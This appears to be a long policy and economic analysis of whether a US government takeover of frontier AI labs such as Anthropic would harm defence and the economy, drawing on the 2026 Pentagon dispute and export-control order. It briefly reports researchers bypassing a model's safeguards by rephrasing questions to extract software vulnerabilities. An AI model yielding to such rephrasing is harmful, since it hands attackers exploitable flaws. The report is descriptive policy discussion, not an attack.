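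No commander would want to call a company for permission during an attack. The Pentagon's best example of such a veto comes from a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025. In a declaration to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's two restrictions.

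In practice, the veto was narrow. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and the company could neither see how the department used Claude nor enforce its two prohibitions by technical means. The department could also buy from other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors and that none of them would ever hold a veto. A lab's veto therefore justifies a takeover only if that lab can do something important that no willing supplier can. In late 2026 the leading American labs were only weeks apart in capability, so this was not true of most military tasks.

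People with defence experience disagree about whether government control would help. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic. In October, Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. He and other former officials argued that the company's position strengthens America's advantage in AI, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

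### How the judges viewed supplier reliability

In September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might stop Claude from carrying out a mission. The ruling is the best legal authority for supporters of government control, although it concerned a decision to drop a supplier rather than seize one.

That fear came partly from an incident in which an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about its use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that press reports in the court record connected the question to Palantir, a software company, and to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode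 was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product under the 2018 procurement law even with good intentions, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it could not turn Claude off remotely. The judges answered that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber" and will need new versions, whose behaviour Anthropic shapes in training. They also allowed the department to make a clean break instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude.

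Two of the judges had raised concerns at the May hearing about unpredictability as well as intent. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," Katsas said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the model a "black box". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Henderson saw no evidence of malice and considered the designation "a spectacular overreach".

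In her dissent, Henderson read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that the law targets deliberate and deceptive subversion and does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and becoming an official security threat.

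The majority was right that a supplier can build its own judgement into each new model, but its opinion is less convincing on whether the Pentagon was helpless against this. Lin found that the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. These tests should catch a model that refuses to help plan a strike, though they cannot cover every situation. The government also conceded in her court that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The department would have to test a state-owned lab's models just as carefully.

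The ruling's logic also counts against a seizure. If the people who train a model might make it refuse at a critical moment, that danger would grow in a lab whose staff were working for the state against their will. The Pentagon might not notice if one resentful engineer tampered with the training data, whereas it could read Anthropic's two prohibitions in the contract.

### Classified data

A government lab could train models on data that companies cannot buy. The US Department of Energy's National Laboratories, some of which design and maintain nuclear weapons, hold decades of experimental records. Their supercomputers also produce new data by simulating nuclear reactions, the ageing of materials and the effects of weapons. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes a loop in which AI helps design a simulation, a supercomputer runs it, and the results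 help train the next model.

The state can do this without taking over a lab. Congress set aside $150 million for the National Laboratories to build such models with private companies, and Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting. A takeover might shorten the vetting and put more of a lab's researchers on the problem, but each would still need a personal clearance.

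Grogan expects classified AI to diverge permanently from commercial AI, because the two would learn from different data and follow different rules. The armed forces' models might then become very good at specialised work such as checking the nuclear stockpile, but miss improvements that commercial labs make for ordinary customers. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the classified or commercial models were ahead, since nobody could run public tests on the classified ones.

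### Protecting weights from foreign spies

The security argument for government control is the most serious, because theft could wipe out the national lead without anyone noticing. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes this argument most fully. Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, which advises on AI and national security, and spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators.

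They concluded that the Chinese state has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. Insiders had told them in an earlier investigation that foreign states regularly stole leading models' weights. One researcher described a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". On this view, the United States has no lead to lose until it secures the labs. In the scenario that worries them most, China watches an American lab come close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), copies what it needs, sabotages the lab and finishes the work at home.

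Competition makes it hard for a lab to improve its security alone. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that, at a guess, the company expected the government to punish poor security only lightly, but thought strict security might make it lose the race. On that reasoning, even executives who understood the danger would spend too little on preventing it. A state that controlled all the labs could require guarded buildings, isolated networks and vetted staff at all of them at once, so that none fell behind the others.

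Much of their evidence comes from unnamed people, so outsiders cannot check it. Public cases of theft, such as Linwei Ding's at Google, do not establish that Chinese spies routinely obtain the best weights. If spies were routinely passing those weights to Chinese companies, the companies should match American models sooner than the two to seven months that outside tests find. But China's government could be keeping stolen models for its own hackers. "Penetrated" could also mean that a lab employs an informer, which is much less serious than losing the weights.

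A takeover would not quickly protect the labs from spying and sabotage. Harris and Harris warn that American data centres contain Chinese components that could hide tools for both, and that replacing the suppliers will take years. They also note that many researchers at the labs are Chinese nationals, whom the Chinese state might pressure through their families. Excluding these researchers would make spying harder but would also remove some of the people who keep the labs ahead. Many of Harris and Harris's recommendations do not require a national project.

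Government involvement can even add security weaknesses. CSIS points out that every new partner with access to shared data gives attackers another way in. Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, has used stolen access keys and hijacked cloud accounts to reach sensitive data without attacking its best-defended targets directly.

Whether security justifies a takeover depends largely on how often theft succeeds. If spies copy every new model within days, the lab's real lead is already close to zero, and a secure lab with a one-month lead would be an improvement. If spies rarely succeed, the state would give up months of real lead to prevent the occasional theft of a model that will soon be outdated.

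### What control would cost the armed forces

The state's model would age, and fewer people would be looking for the model's faults. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reportedly found that they could get Fable 5 to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Roytburg recounts that they took the finding to the White House, which led to the export-control order. Anthropic thought the problem minor, and dozens of security executives signed a letter defending the capability as normal. Even so, people outside the lab found it because they could use the model, and only testers with a clearance could examine a classified one.

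A takeover might also leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers. Once the government owned a lab, officials would be tempted to send it most of their work, if only to justify the purchase. Rival labs would then have less reason to spend money on classified networks or military versions of their models.

Taking over a defence contractor may not improve it, and having other suppliers can matter more than controlling one. In April 1942, President Roosevelt ordered the US Navy to take over Brewster Aeronautical, which was badly behind on its orders for naval aircraft. The Navy changed the management and returned the company about a month later. The takeover did not cause Brewster's problems, which began earlier, but the company never became a good supplier. It built 735 Corsair fighters before the Navy cancelled the contract in 1944. The fleet still got its aircraft because Vought and Goodyear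 were building thousands of the same fighter.

Officials who run a lab would also have to judge its work, some of which is much easier to measure than the rest. They can count the orders a model refuses, the staff with clearances and the offices that have installed the software, but it is harder to measure whether a model gives sound advice in untested situations. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for the measurable part of a job draw effort away from the rest. A lab that wanted to please the Pentagon could train its model never to refuse, and officials would record an improvement even if the model had become more likely to agree to a bad plan.

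Commercial customers partly correct for this by leaving when a product disappoints them. A soldier who dislikes the official model usually cannot switch to another. The Pentagon could recreate some of this pressure by letting units choose among several suppliers, which it could do without taking over any of them.

### How the Pentagon removed Claude

The armed forces have had to change AI supplier once. On 5 March 2026, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by the start of September. The order also applied to defence companies' contracts with the department.

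Civilian agencies, acting on Trump's order, moved faster. Several cut off access within days, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told Lin's court that contractors faced cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, and some would have to re-engineer products they sold to the Pentagon. This is evidence of disruption, but it comes from companies that opposed the policy and does not estimate the cost.

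The ban soon narrowed. Lin suspended one of the two designations on 26 March, and the administration then cleared the way for government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. The other designation remained in force, and her order did not stop the Pentagon from changing suppliers. Government lawyers had also accepted that the suspended designation would not stop contractors from using Claude to write software for a national-security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Contractors could therefore use Claude to build military software while the department was removing it from its own networks.

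On 15 June, about 100 days into the 180-day period, the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. That was ahead of an even pace. It said it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" and promised a "diverse suite" of tools.

The obvious replacements were OpenAI, Google and xAI. In mid-2025 the Pentagon had given each an agreement worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling as Anthropic's. Google's Gemini had been available on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools, since December 2025, and OpenAI signed its classified agreement as the dispute with Anthropic peaked. The two-thirds figure does not show how much of Claude's work went to each company.

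The figure is also weak evidence of cost or performance. A chatbot that drafts memos and a system that analyses intelligence may each count as one workflow. The department probably moved the easiest ones first, so the last third could take longer than the rest. It also announced the figure during a public quarrel, when it had good reason to make the change sound easy. A better test would compare the old and new models on the same tasks and count the staff hours spent on the switch.

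The National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Department of Defense that intercepts foreign communications, seems to have moved the other way. According to news reports in Lin's court record, the NSA deployed Anthropic's Mythos model in April. By June, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, it was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and Anthropic had engineers working inside the agency. If these reports are right, the department was replacing Anthropic in much of its routine work while relying on the company's best model where quality mattered most.

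The removal suggests that the armed forces can change suppliers within months when several labs offer similar models. It also weakens the case for a takeover, since the Pentagon got the terms it wanted from other companies without seizing any of them. But it is poor evidence of what a seizure would do, because the replacement labs were working at full speed for a customer they had chosen, and Anthropic kept improving its models. After a seizure, the armed forces would be moving their work onto the seized lab just after it had slowed down. If the state took over all the leading labs at once, no undamaged American supplier would be left.

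### Which tasks need the newest model

A lead of a few months matters for only some military work. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Task | What matters most | Is a year-old model good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into well-defended networks | Finding flaws before the other side does | Rarely |
| Defending networks | Finding and repairing flaws before attackers use them | Rarely |
| Intelligence analysis | Accuracy on long and varied material | Sometimes |
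| Choosing targets | Reliability in realistic tests | Only if it has passed them |
| Nuclear stockpile simulation | Special data and computing power | Often |
| Translation | Accuracy in the particular language | Usually |
| Logistics | Correct records and links to other software | Usually |

Cyber operations depend most on the lead, because a software flaw is useful to an attacker only until someone repairs it. If American models can find flaws that models available to China cannot, American hackers can exploit those flaws until a Chinese model catches up or somebody discovers them by other means. A five-month lead gives the hackers time to plan an operation, but if the lead is less than two weeks, Chinese defenders could search their own systems with an equally good model almost as soon as the Americans could. The lead matters less against neglected networks, where old flaws go unrepaired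 for years.

Defending against such attacks depends heavily on private companies, because they write and run most of the software involved. In April 2026, before any general release, Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations to find and repair flaws in critical software. Roytburg quotes Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, as saying of the June export order that taking a model away from attackers also takes it away from defenders. A state that seized a lab and kept its best model secret might help the NSA break into foreign networks while leaving American hospitals and power companies easier to attack.

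The newest model may be the wrong choice for weapons that select their own targets. Amodei objected that Claude made too many mistakes for such work, and a change of owner would not correct them. The armed forces need a model whose failures they understand, and learning how a model fails takes long testing under realistic conditions. By the time they finish, the lab will probably have released a better model that they have not tested.

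Logistics and translation depend less on newer models. A newer model might plan deliveries of spare parts slightly better, but an army with inaccurate stock records would gain more from correcting them. Operators also benefit from keeping the same model, because they learn which kinds of output tend to be wrong and can check those. Translators may need an update when slang or technical vocabulary changes, but they can often give the existing model a word list instead.

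In the earlier example, the takeover made another five of every ten tasks possible. If most of these are routine, the armed forces gain even though their model falls behind, so critics are wrong to say that defence must end up worse off. But a willing supplier or an open-weight model could do the same routine work without a takeover. If most of the extra tasks are cyber operations, the armed forces gain permission to use a model that is steadily becoming less useful for that work.

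### How rival states would respond

China matters most here because America's AI lead is mainly over Chinese labs. The Cairo Review argues that an American takeover would confirm what many people in Beijing already believe, that American labs are part of a national-security programme. Chinese analysts drew that conclusion from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and reports about Anthropic engineers at the NSA. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese labs were as deeply involved with China's military, although an American official had alleged in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping that military.

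China would not necessarily nationalise its labs in return. Its government already influences them through model registration, access to state-funded compute, purchasing and party channels. The Cairo Review expects it to tighten these controls before seizing anything, for example by demanding access to models or restricting their use abroad. It might go further during a war over Taiwan, or if a lab became indispensable and resisted official guidance. It might also do so if American labs reached a dangerous new level of capability while China still depended on companies whose interests differed from the state's. An American takeover could make Chinese leaders think this last situation was close.

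Beijing also risks weakening its own labs if it takes them over. They depend on young engineers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment, and official documents stress pay, mobility and support for private firms. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalised lab could fall behind, even with privileged access to compute, if its best researchers left or it spent its time reporting to officials.

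A takeover could therefore lengthen or shorten the American lead, depending on how China responded. In the last column of the earlier table, the lead had shrunk to less than two weeks. If China responded with heavy control that slowed its labs by 20%, the lead would be 2.8 months. If it responded with more money and compute that made them 20% faster, the United States would be two months behind. Stalin's response to Hiroshima is a precedent for speeding up. Two weeks after the bombing, he set up a committee with sweeping powers to accelerate the Soviet bomb project, but he was reacting to a weapon the United States had just used rather than to a change in who controlled a laboratory.

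A takeover could also make a lab a more likely target for attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage a rival's AI project if they thought it might give that rival permanent dominance. A lab under military direction would look more like such a project than a company selling software to banks would. The risk of misunderstanding would be higher still if the state moved the lab's work to a nuclear weapons laboratory. CSIS warns that American officials might mistake an attempt to steal commercial AI secrets there for spying on nuclear systems, and retaliate more strongly than the attempt warranted. Fear of such retaliation might also deter some spies.

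Other governments would have to decide whose models to rely on. The Cairo Review expects episodes like the June export order to push them towards Chinese open-weight models. Allies that adopted those models would be harder to work with in a joint operation if their systems handled the same intelligence differently from American ones.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, has suggested an international AI safety body, possibly including China, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities. A takeover would complicate this, because inspectors would be asking for access to a military programme instead of a private company. It would also remove one obstacle, because a government that controls its labs can keep a promise to restrain them.

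## How a takeover would reach the wider economy

The last premise of the self-defeat argument is that a takeover that damages a lab also hurts the wider economy. The lab alone is too small to cause a large shock. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $68 billion a year, about 0.2% of US output. A larger shock would have to come through other people and companies: shareholders who spend less, builders who cancel data centres, lenders who lose money, firms that depend on the lab's models, and investors who start to worry about their own property.

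### Private losses and social losses

Shareholders can lose far more than the country does. If the state takes $100 billion of shares and pays nothing, the shareholders lose $100 billion, but taxpayers gain an asset worth about as much. If Anthropic's customers move to OpenAI, OpenAI's owners gain much of what Anthropic's owners lose. The country as a whole becomes poorer only when it misses out on something useful, for example if a company cancels a data centre that would have been worth more than it cost, or a hospital loses software that has no good substitute.

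Suppose a takeover cuts Anthropic's value by 40%, or $600 billion. Suppose also, for illustration, that $350 billion of that is profit the state will now collect, $150 billion is profit on sales that rivals will make instead, and $100 billion is the value of services that nobody will provide. Only the last $100 billion is a loss to society, a sixth of what shareholders lose. The social loss could be larger, because the share price excludes what customers gain beyond what they pay. For example, a hospital that spends $1 million a year on AI and saves $3 million would be $2 million a year worse off without it.

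A transfer of wealth from shareholders to the state can still slow the economy. Shareholders who lose money may cut their spending at once, while few taxpayers would spend more because the state had acquired a lab.

### Household spending

A common estimate is that Americans spend about three cents less a year for every dollar their shares lose. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek reached it in 2021 by comparing American counties where people owned a lot of shares with counties where they owned few. When the stock market rose, jobs and pay in local businesses such as restaurants grew more in the counties where people owned more shares. The difference implied that people spent an extra 3.2 cents a year for each extra dollar of wealth.

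If spending falls by three cents a year for each dollar of lost share value, a $3 trillion fall in AI shares would cut spending by about $90 billion a year, roughly 0.3% of an economy that produces about $32 trillion. But $3 trillion is twice Anthropic's value, so the fall would have to spread to chip makers and cloud companies. If only Anthropic's shares fell, and they fell by 40%, spending would drop by $18 billion a year, or 0.06% of output.

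Even the $90 billion is probably a little high. Foreigners own nearly a fifth of American shares, so American households would bear about $2.4 trillion of the loss and cut their spending by about $72 billion. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly only since November, and many owners may not have started spending their gains. The Federal Reserve could also lower interest rates to encourage other spending.

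### Data-centre investment

Cancelled investment could do more damage than a fall in consumer spending. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a January bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, estimated that spending on American data centres and chip factories had reached 1% of US output by mid-2025 and had added an average of 0.4 percentage points a year to economic growth over three years. Some of the equipment was imported, so the true contribution was smaller.

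The boom has grown since then. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) put the largest cloud companies' spending on AI infrastructure at roughly $725 billion in 2026. They also cite a projection that total capital spending will exceed $1 trillion in 2027. The 2026 figure equals 2.3% of US output, but it includes spending abroad and isn't directly comparable with the bulletin's figure.

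The next table adds a cut in this investment to the $90 billion fall in household spending, on the assumption that half the money would have gone on imports or projects in other countries.

| Cut in AI infrastructure spending | Investment lost | Lost US output from that cut | Total with lower household spending | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing | $90 billion | 0.3% |
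| 10% | $73 billion | $36 billion | $126 billion | 0.4% |
| 20% | $145 billion | $73 billion | $163 billion | 0.5% |
| 40% | $290 billion | $145 billion | $235 billion | 0.7% |

Anthropic's compute commitments average about $45 billion a year, or 6% of the $725 billion. So even if the lab stopped buying and nobody else wanted the chips, the cut would be smaller than in the 10% row. A cut of 20% or more would require other labs to lose funding too.

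Economic growth could slow even if investment didn't fall. If spending stayed at $725 billion in 2027 instead of rising to $1 trillion, growth would be about 0.4 percentage points lower, on the same assumption about imports. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) points out that investors are counting on rapid adoption of AI, which slow or unpredictable government decisions could delay.

The table leaves out knock-on effects, such as construction workers losing their jobs and spending less. History suggests these effects can be large. Aldasoro and colleagues found that economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average when earlier investment booms ended. The slowdown was greatest after the dot-com boom, even though that boom was small relative to the economy. The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2026 that a moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with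 tighter credit, would lower global growth by 0.4 percentage points. That scenario did not involve a takeover.

Some of the cancelled data centres might have lost money anyway. PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* describes a July 2026 study by the BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul. In his model, companies competing for a few dominant positions commit too much money too early, and a larger boom leads to a deeper bust. If he is right, cancelling some of the construction would be a smaller loss to society than it appears. But a takeover could also be the disappointment that sets off the bust, and critics could then blame the government for losses that would have happened anyway.

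### Lenders and suppliers

Direct losses to lenders would probably be modest. Private credit funds, which lend to companies without going through banks, had more than $200 billion of loans outstanding to AI-related companies, nearly 8% of their lending, according to a bulletin by Aldasoro and colleagues. If a fifth of those loans failed and the funds recovered half the money, they would lose about $20 billion, less than 1% of the $2.2 trillion they manage. Aldasoro and colleagues expected the loans to reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030, so the total has probably grown since then.

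Lenders charged AI-related companies 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers. They apparently thought lending to AI companies was about as risky as other lending, while shareholders expected extraordinary profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either the lenders had underestimated the risk or the shareholders had overestimated the profits.

Nobody can be sure who would bear the losses, because much of the borrowing happens outside the companies' accounts. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a BIS study from March 2026, calls this "shadow borrowing". Separate vehicles borrow from private credit funds and insurers to pay for data centres, and banks provide them with credit lines. If a seized lab stopped paying rent, the loss could pass through a vehicle to a bank or insurer that had never dealt with the lab. In June, the BIS also warned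 that borrowers might be pledging the same asset to several lenders (Quartz, 2026).

Many companies that supply AI labs also own shares in them. In *The economics of the AI boom*, vikrambahure estimates that OpenAI has promised its suppliers about $1.15 trillion over a decade, including roughly $350 billion to Broadcom, $300 billion to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft. OpenAI has raised more than $170 billion from investors, much of it from suppliers. If a takeover hurt such a lab, these companies would lose orders and their shares in the lab would fall in value.

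### The export-control order of June 2026

The closest real example of sudden state intervention came in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while only a few trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, to find flaws in software. A week before the models' release, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for the government to review powerful models before they are released.

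Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to SiliconANGLE, which cites the Wall Street Journal, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said the White House had asked Amodei to fix or withdraw the model and that Amodei had declined.

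At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to obtain a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

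The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers, whom the order did not ban from using them. Its older models stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the government had never before enforced export controls against access to a running model. It had applied them to chip shipments, and foreigners' use of American software over the internet had not generally counted as an export.

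On 26 June, the department let some American organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The order had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own services and then on the big cloud platforms.

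Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company did to end the dispute. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research.

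Anthropic reported that every older model it tested, including a rival's model whose weights anyone can download, could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report. If so, the order prevented little harm. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the government did not publish criteria that would have let outsiders judge its decision.

For 18 days, officials decided who could use two of Anthropic's models, though they did not direct its research. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington soon made a similar move with a competitor, asking OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement with Anthropic a "fragile truce".

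### What customers lost and what they did instead

Businesses that had built the new models into their work had to stop mid-task. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that these businesses had no warning, and usually had no claim under their contracts because Anthropic was obeying the law. Firms normally plan for a supplier's technical failure or bankruptcy, but few had planned for a government order that the supplier could do nothing about.

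Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have depended on it heavily. Many developers were still evaluating it, and The Next Web reports that they went back to GPT-5.5 or to Anthropic's earlier Opus models. Most of them lost the improvement but could still use the tools they had used the week before.

Other developers quickly offered alternatives. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes open-weight coding models from Cohere, Moonshot and Z.ai as a second source that companies could use immediately. Graylin and Rosenwasser see GLM-5.2 as a response to the order, along with an open model from Rio de Janeiro's city government and a Japanese model that its developer advertised as free of export-control risk. Leading models take too long to train for the order to have prompted their development, so it can have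 influenced only when they were released and how they were advertised.

Many companies could switch because they already had several suppliers. DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot* cites a survey by the investment firm a16z in which 81% of enterprises used three or more model families. Switching still took work, because a company has to rewrite some of its instructions and check that the replacement works.

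Customers also didn't know how long Fable 5 would be unavailable. In June, FutureSearch's middle forecast was that it would return on 22 July, with likely dates running to the end of January 2027. That forecast would have justified a firm spending a week moving to another model, but Fable 5 returned sooner than expected.

The model Anthropic had withdrawn returned with a new filter that blocked more harmless coding requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users also complained about blocked answers to basic biology questions and usage limits for subscribers. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* later found that businesses were choosing cheaper models, including Anthropic's own Opus 5, which was released in late July and soon overtook Fable in business spending. That article attributes the shift mainly to price. Anthropic's total revenue kept growing that quarter.

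The effect abroad is harder to judge. CEPA, a think tank, writes that European and Asian customers are looking for less erratic suppliers. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, Chinese open-weight models have gone from less than 2% of usage to about 61% among the top models. But they wrote less than three weeks after the order, and the rise began in late 2024, so most of it must have other causes, such as lower prices.

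### How far a short withdrawal resembles a takeover

A takeover would probably make a lab's models fall behind gradually, whereas a withdrawal is sudden and soon over. Customers would have months to test alternatives, so they would suffer less disruption on any particular day, but the total losses could still be larger than those from a withdrawal.

A hypothetical firm has 100 programmers who each cost $1,000 a day, and the best model makes them 5% more productive than the next best would. Losing the best model would cost the firm $5,000 a day, or $60,000 over the 12 weekdays of the June withdrawal, plus the cost of switching. If a takeover removed the same advantage permanently and rival models closed the gap steadily over three months, the firm would lose about $160,000 before it had an equally good model from another supplier.

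Customers who lost Fable 5 in June could still buy GPT-5.5, because a rival was close behind and free to sell. If the state controlled every leading American lab and withdrew their best models from commercial use, customers would have to wait for open-weight models to catch up, and American firms would have no advantage over foreign ones using the same models. The June order therefore suggests that businesses can cope with losing one lab's newest model, but it is weak evidence about a takeover of the whole industry.

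Labs might also become more cautious after a takeover. Linthicum, the analyst Roytburg interviewed, warned that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order. Customers would then go without a product that already existed. Forrester's *Total Recall* argues that American companies must now assume that a model's availability depends on national-security policy as well as on the supplier's plans.

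### Confidence in property rights

A seizure could also make investors in other industries fear for their own property. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson found in 2005 that countries whose governments were less able to take property had much more investment and higher incomes. They compared countries whose institutions had differed for generations, so their result is weak evidence of what a single seizure would do to the United States.

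The carmaker Chrysler's 2009 bankruptcy is a closer comparison. The government financed it on terms that gave secured lenders about 29 cents on the dollar and gave most of the new company's shares to a health fund for retired workers, which would normally have ranked below those lenders. Critics predicted that lenders would charge other unionised companies more. Deniz Anginer and Joseph Warburton found no such effect, but Bradley Blaylock, Alexander Edwards and Jared Stanfield found that bonds in heavily unionised industries lost value around the bailout.

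Neither study found a loss of confidence across the whole economy. If a government seized a lab, investors would probably worry most about other AI companies, and perhaps about chip makers and satellite operators, whose products governments also consider strategic. The fear could spread to other industries if the government refused to pay compensation or ignored a court ruling, because any owner could then imagine being treated the same way.

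### The rescue problem

A government that weakens a lab may have to pay its bills, a problem that jhallard's essay calls the "bailout trap". In the essay's scenario, the weakened lab's failure would hurt the technology companies on which much of the economy's growth depends. The government cannot let that happen, so it guarantees the lab's loans and compute commitments.

The lab is vulnerable because its customers can leave more easily than it can drop its compute contracts. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and that the company has been offering discounts to customers who commit to multi-year minimum payments. Until more customers accept, a takeover that drove them away could eventually leave the lab unable to pay its suppliers, despite its large cash reserves.

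Suppliers would lose much less than the full value of the contracts if Anthropic failed, because most of the payments are for capacity they haven't yet provided. If they had to rent out $45 billion a year of capacity for 30% less, they would lose $13.5 billion a year. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft could absorb their shares of the loss, but a company that had borrowed to build a single site for Anthropic might not survive.

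The government could also refuse to guarantee anything and put the lab through bankruptcy, which under American law lets a company drop contracts it no longer wants and keep operating. In 2009, the government put about $50 billion into General Motors and took it through bankruptcy in about six weeks. The company came out with much less debt, but the government lost about $11 billion when it sold its shares. A lab would be harder to save this way, because its employees would be left with worthless shares while rivals tried to hire them.

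Guarantees are tempting because the budget initially records only a small part of what they could cost. Suppose the state guarantees $900 billion of commitments, with a 10% chance that the lab fails and a 30% loss if it does. Federal budget rules generally count the expected cost, here $27 billion, but the state would pay $270 billion if the lab failed. State control would also make failure more likely if it drove away customers.

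Rescues also tend to grow. Support for AIG rose from $85 billion in September 2008 to about $182 billion the following year. The government eventually made a profit of about $23 billion, so a large guarantee doesn't have to lead to a large loss. But AIG had insurance businesses that kept their value while the government looked for buyers, whereas an AI lab that makes no progress for two years has little left to sell.

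If rescuing one lab convinced suppliers that the government would back any important lab, they would sign riskier contracts with OpenAI too. OpenAI and Anthropic together have commitments of about $2 trillion.

### What the public might gain

The public could receive a share of the labs' profits. Graylin and Rosenwasser list a bill by Senator Sanders that would give a public fund a 50% stake in frontier labs. The government already collects 21% of company profits in federal tax. If a lab made $100 billion a year before tax, a half share of the remaining $79 billion would bring in another $39.5 billion.

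The public would gain these profits only if the state paid less for the stake than it was worth. A fair market price already includes the profits that investors expect, so a government that pays it gains only if the lab does better than expected. If the state pays nothing, it gains what the shareholders lose, and the country as a whole is no richer.

AI could also become cheaper if a takeover spread the lab's capability to competitors. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, so competitors with equally good models would have plenty of room to cut prices. A 30% cut on $68 billion of yearly sales would save customers about $20 billion. Most of that would be a transfer from the lab's owners, but customers would also start using AI for tasks that weren't worth the old price, which would be a gain for the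 country.

However, the same profit margin pays for new models. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development in those six months. If competition removed the margin, customers would have cheaper AI for a while, but better models might then take longer to arrive.

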